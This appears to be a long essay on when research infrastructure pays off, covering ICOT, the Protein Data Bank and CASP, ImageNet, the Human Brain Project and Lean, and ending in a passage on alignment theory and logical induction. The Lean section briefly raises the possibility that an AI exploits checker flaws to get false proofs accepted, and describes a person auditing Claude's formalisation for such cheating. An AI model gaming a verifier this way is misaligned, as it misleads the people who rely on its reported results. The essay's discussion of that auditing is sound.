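The ideas behind the language lasted longer than the machines. Ueda's lecture describes how GHC and its relatives led to *concurrent constraint programming*, in which processes communicate by adding to and checking a shared store of partial information. Related work led to Constraint Handling Rules, a language for writing programs that solve systems of constraints, and to languages for high-performance computing. After reading a paper of Ueda's on the project, the American computer scientist Ian Foster wrote to him that two of these languages had long disappeared, but that a third, Swift, was concurrent logic programming "in another guise". Shapiro is still developing the approach, and *GLP* (2026) presents a concurrent logic programming language for AI.

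These ideas were also among the cheapest things the project produced. Ueda wrote the first working version of GHC in a day and a half, in an existing Prolog system. British researchers and Shapiro had already designed similar languages, so some version of the idea would probably have appeared without ICOT. But ICOT brought these people together in Tokyo in October 1983 and gave them the demanding problem of designing a language in which one could write a whole operating system for a parallel machine. Shapiro looked at the draft requirements and said "Too many good features", which led the group to ask how few features would do. As with the Weil conjectures, this tool was developed because a problem required it, whereas ICOT built the processors before any application needed them.

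The project also had effects outside Japan. Bibel lists MCC and several European programmes as direct consequences of it. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thinks its main impact abroad was on how governments organised research, since companies and universities in Europe had previously had almost no contact across borders. Much of this was a response, partly out of fear, to the announcement in 1981, before ICOT had built anything.

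The Fifth Generation project should be compared with the next-best use of its ¥54 billion. Bibel compares it with a world without the project, but almost any computer research on that budget would have trained people and produced papers. Ueda thinks that comparing a real project with its alternatives is almost impossible, and that even 25 years is too soon to judge its concepts. He is probably right about the project as a whole, but some parts of the comparison could be tested.

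To compare speed, ICOT could have given a small team ordinary workstations and a budget for compilers, then run the same applications on the workstations and the special processors every year and counted the full cost of each. If the small team had matched the special processors for a fraction of the money, that would have been good evidence for stopping work on them. The IBM Japan result and the later KLIC experiment both suggest that the team would have matched them, at least for single processors. They are weaker evidence about large parallel machines, where communication matters more. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, found that KLIC's performance across several machines depended wholly on the standard message-passing software it ran on, whereas PIM had its own network.

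For applications, Shapiro proposed that ICOT give about 50 outside groups ¥10 million a year each to build programs they wanted for themselves. The grants would total about ¥500 million a year, roughly a tenth of the project's average annual spending, and he expected a much higher return from them than from a team inside ICOT. To test this, one would compare the number of grant-funded programs still in use several years after the grants ended with the number from ICOT's own teams.

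The claim about training needs a comparison group too. Companies may have sent ICOT their best young engineers, who would have done well anywhere. If companies had nominated twice as many engineers as ICOT could take and drawn lots for the places, MITI could have followed both groups for 20 years and seen whether the ICOT group published more, moved more freely between firms and universities, or ran better laboratories. MITI could also have followed a third group given places at ordinary universities, which would have cost much less than a thousand-processor computer.

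## Protein structures, labelled images and a simulated brain: who uses the infrastructure?

Most of ICOT's software was of little use to outsiders without one of ICOT's machines. Cyc was rarely tested against rivals in public, as it was in the Halo pilot's chemistry exam. By contrast, an archive of protein structures and a collection of labelled photographs each had huge numbers of outside users and a public contest built around it. Europe's Human Brain Project had some outside users but no such contest. It ran for ten years and cost €607 million, and at the end scientists still disagreed about what it had achieved.

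### The rules that filled the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, scientists traditionally grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the position of each atom from how the rays scatter. In the 1960s they had done this for only a handful of proteins, and shared the results by sending boxes of punched cards through the post.

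At a symposium in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to run a shared archive at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) opened that October with seven structures. Helen Berman, who helped Hamilton set it up, recalls with Vallat and Lawson in *The data universe of structural biology* (2020) that people already expected such data to help predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. The PDB could therefore contribute to a hard research problem from the start, but it did not depend on doing so, because crystallographers wanted one another's structures anyway. For example, a known structure makes it much easier to work out the structure of a similar protein from its crystal.

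Depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank was voluntary at first, and Tom Koetzle, who took over the archive when Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them it existed. In the 1980s some crystallographers began to argue that deposit should be required for publication, and Fred Richards of Yale circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989 that let scientists delay the release of their data. Virtually all the relevant journals eventually made deposit a condition of publication. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2014) recount in *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* that the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, a US funding agency, also required deposit from its grantees in the early 1990s.

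EMPIAR, an archive where electron microscopists have been able to deposit their raw images since 2012, gives some idea of what happens without such rules. By 2020, only about 4% of the three-dimensional maps deposited elsewhere over the same period had raw images in EMPIAR. Raw images are bulky and fewer people need them, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsory deposition. Still, the share was low even though the field has a strong tradition of sharing.

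*The role of structural bioinformatics resources* reports that scientists deposited 9,250 structures in the PDB in 2011 alone, more than in the archive's first 25 years. The PDB passed 100,000 structures in 2014 and 160,000 by early 2020, and *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* (2024) reports more than 227,000. By 2019 users were downloading structures 900 million times a year.

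*PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that reproducing the structures in the archive would cost around $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 each. Very little of that cost belongs in F in the break-even rule, because funders had already paid for the experiments to find out, for example, how a particular enzyme works or where a drug binds. The archive only had to collect, check and distribute the results.

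Heavy use made the original file format hard to replace. The format was based on an 80-column punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file, so curators had to split large structures across several files. Crystallographers had a better format by 1997, but hundreds of programs relied on the old one, and the main software developers did not agree to switch until 2011.

### A contest with hidden answers

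In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since. Experimenters who have just solved a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino-acid sequence before releasing the structure. Prediction groups typically have three weeks to send in their models. Assessors compare each model with the experimental structure without knowing who made the model. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers choose proteins that are harder to predict than a typical new entry in the Protein Data Bank.

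The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors average the percentages of amino acids that a model places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A model with 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 77.5.

The hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relative in the archive. In the decade before 2018, the best group's median score on these stayed below 50. AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from the company DeepMind, reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Its median across all targets in 2020 was 92.4, which *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* describes as within the range of experimental structures.

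*Protein Structure Prediction* compares several groups on the 2020 targets with another measure, the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the rivals compared |
|---|---|---|
| 22 easy targets with relatives in the archive | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 23 with no detectable relative | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| All 87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

AlphaFold 2's rivals did well when they could start from a similar structure in the archive, much as a crystallographer would. AlphaFold 2 had a far bigger lead when there was no similar structure, so it must have learned something more general from the archive than which shapes to copy.

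AlphaFold 2's scores were so good that one assessor wondered whether the group behind it had cheated. In response, a team of biologists offered a protein whose structure they had failed to solve despite having the X-ray data, so nobody could have known the answer. AlphaFold 2's model scored around 80, against around 55 for the next best, and the biologists used it to finish solving the structure.

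PDBe, the European branch of the PDB, thinks AlphaFold would have been impossible without the archive's structures to learn from. It has an interest in thinking so, but no other large supply of solved structures existed. AlphaFold 2 also relied on databases of gene sequences. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing versions of a protein from many species gives clues about which parts lie close together. CASP provided a clear goal and a quick way to convince sceptics, which probably mattered a lot to a company with little history in biology. AlphaFold's public database has since grown from about 300,000 predicted structures to over 214 million.

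CASP tested prediction programs, not the archive. To measure how much the archive helped, someone would have to train the same program on a tenth of the structures and see how much worse it did.

### The photographs that revived neural networks

A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet to provide a much larger set of pictures for computer vision, the field that tries to get computers to recognise what is in an image. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. WordNet's makers had built it for research on language, so ImageNet was itself an unplanned use of someone else's infrastructure.

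For each category, the team collected candidate pictures from web searches and photo-sharing sites. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm that each picture matched its category. This was fast, but it let some errors through. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers did not see alternative labels, such as similar categories. Someone checking a photograph for one breed of dog might easily approve a picture of another. Some words are also ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

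ImageNet's first release had about 5,000 categories with an average of 600 images each, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that it had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. An earlier collection, TinyImages, had 80 million images, but they were only 32 pixels square and nobody had checked them all by hand.

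The yearly contest began in 2010 and used a subset of 1,000 categories, with over a million pictures for training and 100,000 for the test. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and failed if none was right. The winner failed on 28% of the pictures in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet failed on 15.3%, while the runner-up failed on 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

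AlexNet came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The hand-designed vision programs of the time soon stopped gaining much from extra examples. AlexNet had to learn its own features, and its roughly 60 million adjustable numbers were far too many to set with the small datasets of earlier years. A million labelled pictures therefore helped neural-network researchers, then a fairly unfashionable group, much more than they helped the people ImageNet was mainly for. Neural-network researchers could also enter the contest without first persuading anyone that their approach was sound. Within a few years most of the vision field had switched to neural networks. Researchers in other parts of AI took the result as evidence for the general approach of combining large networks, plenty of data and graphics chips.

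ImageNet's builders helped to run the contest, so it was less independent of them than CASP was of the PDB. But they didn't depend on any particular method winning, and the correct labels for the test images were secret. A more serious worry is that a program could raise its score partly by learning the quirks of one flawed collection of images.

### From a simulated brain to shared tools

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer within ten years. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he compares the finished simulation to a flight simulator. Researchers were meant to use it to study diseases, try out drugs and replace some animal experiments.

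In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal and one on graphene from six finalists, and promised each about €1 billion over ten years. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) calls the scheme as much industrial policy as science. Only one of the 25 jury members is known to have been a neuroscientist. The grant proposal was more cautious than the talk. It offered computing infrastructure to support brain research "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the project's early phase, writes in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants thought from the start that a full simulation was unlikely within ten years. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts the proposal would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously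 ambitious goal".

The trouble became public in 2014, when Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience, along with 18 laboratories, from the core programme. On 7 July more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project's approach too narrow and its management closed, and asked for an independent review. If the Commission could not arrange one, they wanted the money to go to ordinary research grants. They pledged to boycott the project's partner schemes if the Commission ignored their requests. More than 800 people eventually signed the letter.

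The project's board agreed to mediation that September. A 27-member committee reported in March 2015, and all but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two colleagues controlled a board that funded their own projects, and that Markram sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him. The committee told the project to set concrete goals it could reach in the time available, concentrate on fewer activities, bring back cognitive neuroscience and open part of the budget to outsiders. Even leading critics supported one part of the plan, the shared data and software.

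That part became most of the project. The project replaced its executive committee, opened six computing platforms in 2016, and in its final years combined them into EBRAINS, a collection of brain atlases, datasets, simulation programs and supercomputing services. In the end, the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

The Human Brain Project's defenders can cite many results. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a five-expert review for the European Commission, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) count over 3,000 publications and 12 spin-off companies. They particularly praise an atlas with detailed maps of over 200 brain areas, which its scientific director, Katrin Amunts, has compared to Google Maps. The project's scientists also discovered six new regions in the front of the brain. John Ngai, who directs the rival American programme, told Scientific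 American (*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, 2023) that EBRAINS was a valuable tool, and defended collecting data without a specific hypothesis. Others credit the project with getting neuroscientists and computer scientists to work together.

The experts' overall verdict was strongly positive, but they found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with little of it available in EBRAINS, and they could not see clearly how the robotics work related to the platform. Frégnac finds the atlases and simulations impressive but thinks the main ideas in brain science have hardly changed. He says he did not use the platforms himself.

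### Who uses EBRAINS?

In September 2023, as the project ended, EBRAINS had 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions. EOSC (2026), a European network for research data, reports that it had 16,000 registered users by February 2026. The two figures may count different things, and someone who registers may never come back. Monthly use is a more useful measure, and Pipa's panel reports that about 1,500 different people used the human brain atlas each month in 2024.

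That is respectable for a specialist tool, and it would be unfair to compare it with the PDB, which has had half a century. The supply of data is more worrying. The panel counted just over 1,000 datasets in 2024, and there were 1,128 in February 2026. Frégnac complains that the project set aside no significant money to make older databases compatible, and asks what fraction of Europe's neuroscience data ever reached it. He suspects the most regular participants were close to the project's leadership, though he knows of no study that has checked.

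A funder cannot tell from these figures whether EBRAINS lets people do better science than they could with the next-best tools. The project set itself 15 performance indicators and exceeded its targets on nine. Most of the indicators on which it did best counted institutions that used the platform or contributed to it. Frégnac points out that the project's goals changed and the Commission often brought in new reviewers, so nobody judged it by the same standard from start to finish.

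The nearest thing to CASP is EPINOV, a trial with 356 epilepsy patients in French hospitals. Around 40% of patients still have seizures after surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy, often because surgeons did not fully identify the tissue where the seizures start. Researchers build a computer model of each patient's brain from scans and recordings, and use it to estimate where that tissue is. The trial randomly assigns patients to two groups, and surgeons see the models for only one group. Viktor Jirsa, who leads the work and is chief science officer of EBRAINS, says he could not have done it anywhere else.

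This is a good test because it compares the model with ordinary surgical planning on an outcome that matters to patients. It is not fully independent, since the model's developers help to run it and the doctors know which patients are in which group. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* reports encouraging individual cases but only preliminary results, and gives late 2026 as the expected end of the evaluation phase. Even a clear success would mainly be evidence for one model, whose basic idea dates from 2008, five years before the project began.

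### What the brain project lacked

Open access does not distinguish these cases very well, because EBRAINS is free to anyone who creates an account, and the PDB and ImageNet are also free. Openness seems necessary for wide use, but people also need a reason to use the infrastructure.

Crystallographers had a reason to use the shared protein structures from the first year, and ImageNet's contest gave researchers a reason to use its images soon after their release. The Human Brain Project spent its first two and a half years building its platforms, and for part of that time it had no cognitive neuroscientists, who were obvious users for a simulated brain. If it had opened a single rough platform in 2014 and tracked who kept using it, it might have learned much earlier which tools people wanted.

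The Human Brain Project also had no definite question to answer. Entrants in CASP predict where each atom in a protein is, and entrants in the ImageNet contest had to identify which of a thousand things was in a picture. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said of the project, "Basically, the 'goal' was to understand the brain." With a goal that vague, no result could have shown the builders that they were wrong, and outsiders could not have beaten them at it.

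### Were the successes simply easier problems?

Protein structure and image recognition may simply have been more tractable than the brain, so that even good organisation would not have changed the outcome. There are good reasons to think so. A protein usually has one main shape, which experimenters can measure, and people can say at a glance whether a photograph shows a crane. Nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs, or how to tell when it is right. The graphene project, which won the same competition and was funded under the same scheme, avoided this kind of crisis. Scientific American's 2015 article attributes that partly to more open management, but also to graphene being a known material that mainly needed engineering.

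But the other problems were harder than they look in hindsight. Good researchers struggled with protein prediction for about 50 years, and progress on the hardest CASP targets was slow for much of that time. A clear test also helped make these problems tractable, because it showed people which methods worked. Difficulty and testability are therefore hard to separate as explanations.

The American BRAIN Initiative is a useful comparison because it also studied the brain and began in the same year. When neuroscientists objected to the early plans, its organisers paused and let a panel of 15 experts spend a year defining the programme in public workshops. The panel chose to develop better tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and research teams competed for the grants. So the organisers did not have to promise a complete simulation just because the brain is hard to study. This is evidence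 about how to avoid a revolt, but it is little evidence about which programme produced more knowledge for its money.

The Human Brain Project also had better results when the question was more definite. Its atlas maps the boundaries between brain areas, and its epilepsy model is used to estimate where a patient's seizures start. Both did much better than the attempt, under the same management, to link every scale of the brain in one theory. This favours the explanation that the full simulation failed because its problem was harder. The project still took too long to concentrate on the parts it could test.

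Another problem with drawing lessons from the PDB and ImageNet is that they are well known because they succeeded. Plenty of forgotten datasets were also free to use, had a clear question and came with a contest. A proper comparison would list the archives and datasets launched in the same years, including the ones nobody used, and check how often those with these features succeeded.

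## Proof checkers: can a foundation pay off late and for an unplanned purpose?

Most mathematicians had no use for proof checkers for about fifty years, whereas crystallographers wanted the contents of the Protein Data Bank from its first year. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began building a proof checker in 1967, and a few small groups continued the work with little money. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released proofs of famous conjectures faster than anyone could read them, and the main reason to believe many of these proofs was that a proof checker had accepted them.

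### How a proof checker works

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier results. The part that people have to trust, the *kernel*, is small enough for an expert to read in full. Much larger programs built around it can fill in dull steps or search for proofs. Bugs in these programs may waste time, but they can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel is sound, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

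Here is a complete theorem and proof in Lean, the checker used for the recent AI results:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

In the first line, `p` and `q` are any two statements and `h` is a proof that both are true. The theorem is that "q and p" then holds too. The second line builds the proof from the second half of `h` followed by the first half. Lean would reject a proof with the halves in their original order, because it would have a proof of `p` where the theorem needs a proof of `q`.

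The kernel checks the second line against the first, but it cannot check whether the first line means what its author intended. If someone defines "prime" wrongly, the kernel will accept a valid proof about the wrong numbers.

### Fifty years with few users

De Bruijn designed Automath so that people could write any mathematics in a form that a computer could check. His university in Eindhoven and the Dutch research council paid for it. In the 1970s one of his doctoral students translated an entire textbook on the number systems into Automath, but few people outside the project used Automath. The length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one is still called the *de Bruijn factor*.

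Mizar, which Andrzej Trybulec started in Poland in 1973, began as an aid to writing mathematical papers. Its language resembles that of a textbook, and lecturers used it to teach logic. Academics, many of them at the University of Białystok, have been building its library since 1989. A journal publishes their entries, so contributors have at least gained publications from their work.

In 1994 an anonymous group of researchers published the QED manifesto, which called for one computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge, with every piece checked. Its supporters held workshops in 1994 and 1995, and then the project stalled. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk later blamed the small number of people doing such work and the lack of a compelling use for the result. He also thought formal proofs looked too different from ordinary mathematics.

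Formalising proofs also took discouragingly long. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a historical figure of 40 hours' work per textbook page. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes eventually filled more than 500 pages, so formalising it at that rate would have taken more than 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. In the break-even rule, c was the cost of ordinary refereeing, which journals mostly get for free. Because c′ was far higher, a proof checker could not have paid for itself, however many proofs it checked.

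Proof checking could pay off where a mistake was very costly. A flaw in the Pentium chip's division cost Intel $475 million in 1994, which gave chip makers a strong reason to pay for formal proofs about their arithmetic circuits. Some did, using other proof checkers.

Lean was also meant for engineers. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct. Mathematicians took it up anyway, and their shared library, mathlib, dates from 2017. Hundreds of volunteers, mostly academics and students, wrote much of the library in their own time. New versions of Lean could break existing definitions and theorems, so the volunteers had to keep repairing the library until the language became stable. Since 2023 a non-profit organisation has employed Lean's developers. According to a speaker's biography on OpenAI's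 forum, Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations, helped to launch the non-profit.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a German mathematician who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, asked the people working on proof checkers to check a theorem of his. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis so that algebraists' tools would work there. The theorem showed that certain spaces built from the real numbers, which they called liquid, have a well-behaved *tensor product*, a way of multiplying spaces together. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof. He thought the theorem might be his most important, but he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

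Johan Commelin led volunteers in translating the proof into Lean. It took them about six months to finish the part that worried Scholze and 19 months to finish the whole theorem, in July 2022.

The proof was correct, apart from small repairs. One repair concerned a minimum that need not exist, a problem Scholze thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed. Commelin also found that a simple, explicit construction could replace one of the most elaborate tools in the argument. Scholze said the work had taught him what made his own proof work. A proof checker had therefore helped with current research well before anyone had a complete library.

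It was still a laborious way to check one theorem. The volunteers came partly because Scholze asked, much as Terence Tao's fame attracted volunteers in 2023, when he organised the formalisation of his own new result. Computational Complexity notes that all the big Lean projects of this period needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. A less famous mathematician with an equally doubtful proof would have struggled to find a team.

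### Did Lean help to find the proofs of 2026?

For two of OpenAI's mathematical results, the complete Lean proof came after the discovery. In September, OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account that this took the agents about 88 hours, and the formalisation another 17. The second result was the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and is roughly the claim that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, OpenAI had an AI-generated proof for all dimensions on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day.

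The record is less clear for VP ≠ VNP. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no quick way to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, although there is one for the determinant. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that he was right. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n table as exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

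*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's statement that an internal research version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. It is unclear from this whether Claude also tried out ideas in Lean during the search. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) puts OpenAI's version, released less than four hours later, at about 440,000 lines.

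Other results suggest that the models can find proofs without a formal version. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the papers came with a complete Lean certificate, so the model had produced the rest without one. In May, OpenAI had announced that a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture. Mathematicians checked that proof themselves.

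Lean's part in training is harder to establish. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems with Lean checking its answers. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing their solutions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, describes Lean as a way to check proofs and doesn't mention using it in training. If the companies did train their later models with Lean, its contribution could be much larger than the public record shows. Sutton's general methods work best when there is a reliable score, and a proof checker provides one for mathematics.

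Lean mattered most as a check in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released the Lean code before any formal paper, and that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Someone reading 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish it. Claude and Alpöge might have found the proof without Lean, but other people could hardly have accepted it.

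### What the check leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes a wrong formal statement as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean, and mentions three researchers who argue that one of OpenAI's formalisations doesn't correspond to the prose proof. A certificate may also cover only part of a result. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted OpenAI's proof that a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres has a counterexample, but the accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many.

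Proof checkers can also have bugs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that people have recently found flaws in Lean that a program could in principle exploit to prove anything. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had funding to do the same job by hand, looked for cheating. He asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it found about 100 among 13.4 million, few enough for a person to read.

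Even a perfect proof check does not explain why a theorem is true. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards it for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says the proof has a Lean certificate and quotes Moshkovitz, his wife, calling the paper impossible to read without AI help. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's later manuscripts as a form of raw research data. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority.

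Whether the infrastructure has solved its target problem depends on what that problem was. De Bruijn wanted reliable checking, and mathematicians now have it. The infrastructure has so far done less to help people understand more mathematics.

### Would AI have made the library cheap anyway?

One interpretation of this history is that decades of formal work proved useful, as its advocates had predicted. Another is that the early work mattered little because AI would have made the library easy to build anyway.

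The Fermat formalisation is the best evidence for the second reading. In August 2026, a swarm of Claude agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of mathlib. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November Anthropic could do the job in 30 hours. The same month, the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. It also formalised the Weil conjectures. Commelin, who now directs the Mathlib Initiative, called Axiom's work impressive.

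These feats are a little less decisive than they look. Lines of code are a poor measure of content, as the two versions of VP ≠ VNP show. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as mathlib, although it is only about five times the size. Thakker describes the fall from 40 hours a page to 17 hours for Navier–Stokes as roughly ten-thousandfold, but the first figure is a person's labour and the second is time on an unstated amount of computing. The change is also very recent. In May 2026 Meta published what it said were formal versions of 26 textbooks, but they were full of errors.

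More importantly, the agents had existing work to build on. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that a formalisation starts from the "tiny fraction" of mathematics already in formal form. For a Lean user, most of that fraction is in mathlib. The models probably also learned much of their Lean from mathlib, since it is the largest public collection of good Lean code. One could test how much mathlib mattered by training a model without it, giving that model Lean and an empty library, and seeing how long it took to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

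Mathlib also provides definitions that people already trust. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement would be hard to rig, because it is only nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the function. A program confirmed that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem proves the same statement that mathlib contains. If each AI company had written its own definitions, readers would have had to check all of them for every result. Lean's public benchmark for AI systems also favours problems that people can state mostly with existing mathlib definitions and about a page of extra setup.

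The second reading is therefore right about most of the proofs in the library. Nobody starting today should pay people to write thousands of routine ones by hand. But it undervalues the checker and the definitions, which users had tested for years before the AI results arrived. The first reading is right that the work paid off, but this didn't happen the way the advocates had said it would. The QED manifesto assumed that people would build the great library. Microsoft was paying for a way to check software, and the volunteers who wrote mathlib were mostly writing for other mathematicians.

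A payoff this late could not have justified the investment beforehand. With the 15% yearly chance of obsolescence from the earlier example, a tool built in 1967 would have had about one chance in 15,000 of still being useful in 2026. The same calculation gives 23% for mathlib, which was nine years old in 2026. Automath did not last until 2026, but Lean still uses one of its main ideas, treating a statement as a type of object and a proof as an object of that type. Work on proof checkers could survive the long wait because it was cheap to continue, and because chip makers, teachers and a few mathematicians had their own reasons to use them in the meantime.

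### Why it worked for mathematics and not for common sense

Like mathlib, Cyc was a large store of logical statements written by hand, but mathematics suits this approach much better because its terms have exact definitions and its theorems have no exceptions. Most of Cyc's rules had exceptions, and no program could check whether a new rule was right. Lean rejects a faulty proof within seconds or minutes, however unreliable its author. That made it easy to accept work from volunteers, and later from AI models that sometimes make things up.

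Each checked theorem is also useful alone. Scholze needed only the parts of mathlib that his proof used, and a correct theorem stays correct when someone adds another. Common sense can't be divided into similarly useful pieces, because a program often can't use one everyday fact without many others.

Mathematics already had exact definitions when the QED plan stalled, so they can't be the whole explanation. Translation took too much labour then, as it did for Cyc, and language models eventually made it much easier in both cases. Cyc and Lean differ in how they can check what a model produces. Cyc can test a model's answer only against the facts that people have entered, so it can't settle a question they left out. Lean needs no stored answer, because the proof contains everything the kernel has to check. Outside mathematics, that advantage depends on someone first writing an exact statement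 of what they want to prove, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to prove that an AI system is safe.

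## Theory-first alignment research: agent foundations and formal guarantees

Alignment researchers have tried to supply exact statements of this kind in two ways. Those working on *agent foundations* look for mathematical definitions of reasoning, planning and choice that would apply to any very capable AI, however its developers build it. Those working on *formal guarantees* want to prove that a particular AI system will stay within stated limits. Neither group seems to have published a case in which its theory made a leading AI model safer, and both changed their plans partly because AI improved faster than they expected.

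### Understanding reasoners before building them

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It planned to understand idealised reasoners, including parts such as planning and self-knowledge, before other people put those parts together into powerful real ones. MIRI did not intend to build one itself. Yudkowsky later dramatised the reason for this approach in "The Rocket Alignment Problem".

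One question in agent foundations was how sure a reasoner should be of a mathematical statement it has not had time to check. Another was how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The plan was for developers to use the answers to design AI systems whose behaviour they could predict. This made most sense if they were going to build advanced AI from parts they understood.

### Logical induction

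Ordinary probability theory can't answer the first question because it ignores the time real reasoners need to work things out. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic, a true mathematical statement follows from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a statement to be at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

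*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents means that the reasoner thinks it 75% likely. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. Traders then buy and sell at those prices. Each trader is a program that chooses its trades based on the day number and the price history, and its daily computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the day number.

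Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 20. By then the trader has spent $10, the most it ever has at risk. From that day every share is certain to pay $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

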